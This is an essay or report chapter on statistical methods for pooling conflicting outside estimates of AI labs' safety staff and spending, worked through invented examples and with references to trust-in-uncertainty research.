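Suppose three outsiders count the safety staff at an invented company, Lab F, under the same definition and for the same date, and get 40, 60 and 150. The ordinary average is 83. This average gives an error of 50 people the same weight whatever the team's size, but errors in such counts tend to be proportional to the size of the team. A method that misses a third of the staff will miss 20 people in a team of 60 and 200 in a team of 600.

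Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, so 40 is as far from 80 as 80 is from 160. The analyst averages the logarithms of the estimates and converts the result back.

Averaging on a logarithmic scale also gives the same answer whether analysts state a share as a percentage or as "1 in N". Suppose one analyst says that 1 employee in 20 works on safety and another says 1 in 80. Averaging the percentages, 5 and 1.25, gives 3.1 per cent, or 1 in 32. Averaging 20 and 80 gives 1 in 50. On a logarithmic scale, both calculations give 1 in 40. Deeks and colleagues likewise tell reviewers to enter ratios, such as the risk in one group divided by the risk in another, as natural logarithms.

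For Lab F, suppose each count has a standard error of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale, so the true number has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 1.28 of the estimate. The calculation has three steps.

1. The natural logarithms of 40, 60 and 150 are 3.69, 4.09 and 5.01. Their average is 4.26, which converts back to 71 people.
2. Averaging three independent estimates divides the standard error by √3, which reduces it from 0.25 to 0.144.
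3. The 95 per cent range is 4.26 ± 1.96 × 0.144, which converts back to 54 to 94 people.

If the counts had different standard errors, the analyst would weight each one by 1 ÷ (standard error)², so a count with half the standard error of another would get four times the weight.

The method doesn't work for a count of zero, because zero has no logarithm. An analyst who finds no safety staff at a company has to report that separately.

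### When the estimates disagree too much

The range of 54 to 94 excludes two of the three counts used to calculate it. The formula used each count's stated error but ignored how far apart the counts were. Based on those errors, the 95 per cent range would be 25 to 65 for the lowest count and 92 to 245 for the highest, which do not overlap.

Chi-squared measures how much the estimates conflict. The analyst divides each logarithm's distance from the average by the logarithm's standard error, squares the result, and adds up the squares. For *N* estimates with correct standard errors, chi-squared should be about *N* − 1. Lab F has three estimates, so its chi-squared should be about 2, but it is 14.7.

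The Particle Data Group deals with moderate conflict by multiplying the standard error of the average by a scale factor:

*S* = √(chi-squared ÷ (*N* − 1)) = √(14.7 ÷ 2) = 2.7

This raises the standard error from 0.144 to 0.39 and widens the range to between 33 and 153 people, which includes all three counts. The central figure stays at 71. The group reasons that at least one source has probably understated its error. Since it does not know which, it assumes that all sources understated their errors by the same factor. Erler and Ferro-Hernandez (2020), in *Alternative to the application of PDG scale factors*, propose a more general method that allows for unknown systematic effects in the measurements.

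Lab F's counts may be too far apart even for a scale factor. When chi-squared divided by *N* − 1 is "very large", the group may either publish no average or make an educated guess at the error. The group gives no exact threshold, but Lab F's value of 7.3 probably qualifies. A post on Science 2.0 accuses the group of breaking its own rule by averaging two conflicting measurements when the scale factor was "evidently too large for a weighted average to have any meaning".

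The group quotes only a range for the masses of many short-lived particles, because different techniques give different answers from the same data. Safety staff counts have much the same problem, so an analyst could reasonably report only that the counts for Lab F range from 40 to 150.

Even the range of 33 to 153 is probably too narrow, because three counts are too few to show reliably how much such counts usually vary. The standard correction for a sample of three replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 4.3, which widens the range to 13 to 383. That is too wide for most purposes, but it fairly reflects how little three conflicting numbers can establish by themselves.

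A scale factor cannot detect an error that all the counts share. If relying on LinkedIn gave all three outside counts a shared error of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, the total standard error would be √(0.144² + 0.3²), or 0.33. Treating that error as independent across the counts would give only 0.23.

The wider range also affects sums. The figure of 71 is a middle value, so the true number is equally likely to be above or below it. But the range extends further above 71 than below, which raises the expected number to about 77 with the scaled error. For twenty labs with estimates like this one, the expected total is therefore about 1,540 people, not the 1,420 found by adding the middle values.

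### Random effects

The scale factor assumes that all three outsiders tried to measure the same thing and were less accurate than they thought. Random-effects pooling instead assumes that each measured something slightly different. Deeks and colleagues describe this assumption in medicine: a drug's true effect may differ somewhat between trials, and these true effects follow a normal distribution.

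For Lab F, the logarithms of the counts have a variance of 0.459. The stated errors account for 0.0625 of that, and the method treats the remaining 0.396 as real differences in what the outsiders counted. The result is 71, with a range of 33 to 153, which matches the scale factor's result because all three counts have the same stated error.

The two methods give different results when one count is more precise. Suppose the person who counted 150 had seen a staff directory and had a standard error of only 0.1.

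| Method | Central figure | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average with scale factor | 114 | 58–225 |
| Random effects | 73 | 30–176 |

If all three people were estimating the same number, the estimate from the person with the directory deserves most of the weight, and 114 is the better figure. If they used different definitions of safety, a precise count under one definition is no more typical than a rough count under another, and 73 is the better average. But 73 averages over whichever definitions they happened to use, and few readers would want that average.

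Random effects are more useful for showing how much the answer could change. Deeks and colleagues recommend a prediction interval, which estimates where the true result of a further study would fall. The interval for the original Lab F counts runs from about 17 to 304. Someone who counted Lab F's safety staff under another definition could therefore get a very different number without making a mistake.

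### Correcting for known bias

Both methods treat the disagreement as unexplained. If the claim records explain some of it, the analyst should correct the figures before combining them. Suppose the count of 40 came from public profiles. Readers' corrections to McAleese's survey suggest that such counts can miss enough people to need multiplying by 1.3 to 2. The geometric mean of 1.3 and 2 is about 1.6, which raises the count to about 64. Suppose also that the 150 includes 60 content moderators, who are outside the scope. Removing them leaves 90.

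The corrected counts are 64, 60 and 90. The corrections are uncertain too, so the analyst might raise the standard errors of the two corrected counts from 0.25 to 0.35. The weighted average is then 68, with a range of 48 to 96. Chi-squared is below 2, so the counts no longer conflict and the analyst doesn't need a scale factor.

| Treatment of 40, 60 and 150 | Central figure | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
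| Stated errors only | 71 | 54–94 |
| Scale factor | 71 | 33–153 |
| Random effects | 71 | 33–153 |
| Corrections for known bias | 68 | 48–96 |

The central figure barely changed because the two corrections nearly cancelled out. Correcting only the low count would have given a simple logarithmic average of 83, and correcting only the high one would have given 60. An analyst who looks for faults only in unwelcome figures can therefore change the answer a lot, even if every correction is valid. A good safeguard is to write down every correction before calculating any average.

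### Balancing inconsistent accounts

Estimates of different quantities can also conflict if they have to add up to a known total. National statisticians have this problem because a country's total income should equal its total spending on what it produces, but the two estimates come from different records. *The Precision of National Income Estimates* (Stone, Champernowne and Meade, 1942) presents a method that adjusts all the figures until they agree and changes the least reliable ones most. It uses least squares, which here means minimizing the sum of the squared adjustments after dividing each squared adjustment by the variance of its figure.

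Suppose another invented company, Lab G, reports exactly 1,000 employees, while outside estimates of its three groups of staff add up to 1,120. The three estimates have to come down by a total of 120, each by an amount proportional to the square of its standard error.

| Group | Estimate | Standard error | Adjustment | Balanced figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 120 | 40 | −38 | 82 |
| Other research | 400 | 50 | −60 | 340 |
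| Everyone else | 600 | 30 | −22 | 578 |
| Total | 1,120 | | −120 | 1,000 |

Reducing all three groups by the same percentage would have left 107 safety staff. Balancing gives 82 because the safety estimate had a large standard error relative to its size. The known total also adds information, which lowers the standard error of the safety figure from 40 to 33.

The Particle Data Group uses a similar method for particles that can decay in several ways, since the shares must add up to one. The method suits AI companies that publish firm totals for staff or spending, as Anthropic now does.

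Balancing can also hide a mistake. If the estimates for Lab G include 100 contractors and the company's total does not, the analyst should remove the contractors, but least squares would reduce the estimate for every group. The analyst should first check whether chance could explain the gap. The combined standard error of the three estimates is 71, so a gap of 120 or more would occur by chance about one time in eleven, which is unusual enough to justify looking for contractors.

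### The case for not pooling

Some epidemiologists prefer to keep conflicting results separate and learn from their differences. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) argues that pooling usually assumes every result is unbiased and estimates the same effect. It instead proposes triangulation, which compares results from different approaches, ideally ones whose biases run in opposite directions. The researcher has to state the likely direction of each bias and check that the approaches address the same question over the same period.

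In one of their examples, drug trials, long-term studies of volunteers and genetic studies all found that lower blood pressure reduced the risk of heart disease. The genetic studies found the largest effect and the trials the smallest. Known biases could not explain this order, because they would have exaggerated the effect in the trials and the long-term studies. The more likely explanation was the length of exposure to lower blood pressure. The trials lasted 4.6 years on average and the long-term studies 13.2, while people carry their genes for life. A pooled average would have hidden the finding that the benefit grows with longer exposure.

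The direction of an estimate's bias can also show whether it is a good test of a claim. Suppose someone claims that less than 5 per cent of OpenAI's staff did technical safety work in spring 2026. Kolter's 200 is probably too high for the middle scope, and it is still only 4.4 per cent of the staff, so it supports the claim. McAleese's much lower count adds almost no support, because a method that misses people would produce a low share whether or not the claim was true.

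Lawlor and colleagues also recommend negative controls, which apply the same method where the true answer should be zero. An analyst who uses a language model to pick out safety papers could run it on a set of astronomy papers. If it labels 3 per cent of them as safety research, it probably mislabels some AI papers that way too, though the rate may differ.

Running several statistical methods on the same data is not triangulation, because faults in the data can affect every result. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* also recommends that researchers choose complementary approaches in advance. Outsiders studying AI companies can rarely do that, because they depend on what the companies and journalists publish. They can still write down each source's likely bias before comparing the numbers.

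Triangulation usually produces a conclusion in words, such as "less than 5 per cent", which may not be enough for a government. An inspector checking whether a lab doubled its safety compute needs two numbers based on the same definition. Estimates are worth pooling when a decision depends on a number and they pass the test for combining. Otherwise, reporting them separately, with their likely biases, is more informative.

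### Writing the result down

People who quote an estimate usually copy one sentence, so many figures lose their caveats. The range, scope, total and date should therefore be in the same sentence as the number. Further details can go in a footnote or methods section, but the analyst should assume that nobody will quote them.

Estimates should separate uncertainty about the definition of safety staff from uncertainty about the count. "OpenAI has between 10 and 200 safety staff" suggests that outsiders know almost nothing. The earlier ranges of 10 to 35 people on controlling future systems and 100 to 200 on all technical safety work are more informative. Most of the gap between 10 and 200 comes from the definition, which readers can choose, but only new evidence can narrow the range within each definition.

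The Particle Data Group (2016) makes a similar separation in its charts of past values. A thick line shows the error before the scale factor is applied, and a longer, thinner line shows the full error, so readers can see how much of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between experiments.

The analyst should also say which uncertainties widen the range most. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* argues that listing every possible uncertainty does not help policy makers much, and that scientists should identify those most relevant to the decision. For Anthropic's safety spending, a regulator would then know to ask for the research share of compute spending and the number of safety staff.

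Rounding should match the uncertainty. Under the Particle Data Group's rules, the size of the error determines how many digits to print, so 0.827 ± 0.119 becomes 0.83 ± 0.12. If Olson's total of 373 could be wrong by a fifth, the same rules would give 370 ± 70.

Finally, a published estimate needs a dated log of revisions, so that readers do not mistake a correction for a change at the company. This is an invented log for Lab F.

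| Published | Estimate | Date it describes | Reason for revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | 71 (33–153) | December 2025 | First estimate |
| 20 May 2026 | 68 (48–96) | December 2025 | Two counts corrected for bias |
| 9 September 2026 | 90 (65–125) | June 2026 | New counts for a later date |

Without the log, someone could report that Lab F had cut three safety jobs by May, even though both estimates are for the same day. The rise to 90 may reflect hiring, but the ranges overlap, so the company may not have grown. A log would also have helped readers of McAleese's survey interpret his revised figures for past years.

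### Whether stated uncertainty costs trust

Analysts and journalists often fear that giving a range will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.52 with the number alone, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the sentence. The small drop for the range could have been chance, but the drop for the sentence was too large to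 explain that way.

The third experiment compared more formats, using a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make readers see the number as less certain. Giving the range alongside the central figure made the number seem less certain without significantly reducing trust in it. Giving the range alone, or writing "±99,000", reduced trust in the number. This matters for estimates of safety spending because the evidence may support a range but no central figure.

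The fourth experiment used figures on immigration, a more divisive subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the number less, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else. Safety spending is also divisive, so this is some reassurance that critics and supporters of AI companies would not react to a range in opposite ways.

van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four experiments with a random-effects model. They measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. A range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 and a verbal statement by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by 0.03 with a range, which could have been chance, and by 0.21 with a verbal statement. In the field experiment, 1,531 BBC readers saw one of three versions of an article on unemployment. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the figure of 3.9 per cent thought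 it less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as other readers did.

That BBC range was much narrower than most ranges for safety investment. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range on 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 per cent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10 to 34 per cent. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no clear effect on trust in the source. A vague statement that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust in both.

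Neither set of experiments found that admitting uncertainty increased trust, so analysts can't justify ranges by saying that readers will trust them more. Other studies are less consistent. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a reanalysis of early research found that 25 to 49 per cent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones, which could tempt an analyst to understate the error.

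All these experiments measured first reactions. Leaving out uncertainty may do more harm later, when new evidence contradicts the original number. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised trial on announcements about COVID-19 vaccines, concluded that unwarranted certainty can help at first but cause damage in the long run. As more companies publish accounts, new evidence on safety investment is likely to emerge, and it may contradict earlier estimates.

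### False certainty

In *The lure of incredible certitude*, Manski (2019) criticises economists and other researchers for routinely reporting single figures as though they were certain. Economists often explain this habit by researchers' incentives. Manski considers several justifications for it and concludes that false certainty is appealing in limited contexts at most and should not be general practice.

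Policy makers often prefer a single number, and readers given only a range may pick whichever end suits them. Publishing a central figure with the range partly meets this demand, and the trust experiments also favour it, but the central figure needs its own justification. The average of 68 for Lab F has some support because it comes from three corrected counts that agree reasonably well. There is no such support for using the midpoint of the range for Anthropic's safety spending, because the ends of that range come from multiplying extreme assumptions and the calculation doesn't show where between them the true figure is most likely to be.

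A newspaper might nevertheless take that midpoint, $600 million for the first half of 2026, double it and print this sentence:

> Anthropic spends an estimated $1.2 billion a year on AI safety.

Readers would probably miss the only warning, the word "estimated". The sentence also turns six months into a year at a company whose costs are rising quickly, and it does not say what counts as safety. A better version is longer, but someone could quote its first sentence alone without misleading anyone:

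Anthropic spent about $230 million to $970 million on technical safety work in the first half of 2026, according to an outside estimate that excludes misuse filters and research that also advances capabilities. The range is wide mainly because the company has not published how much of its compute spending went to research and development, or how many of its staff work on safety.
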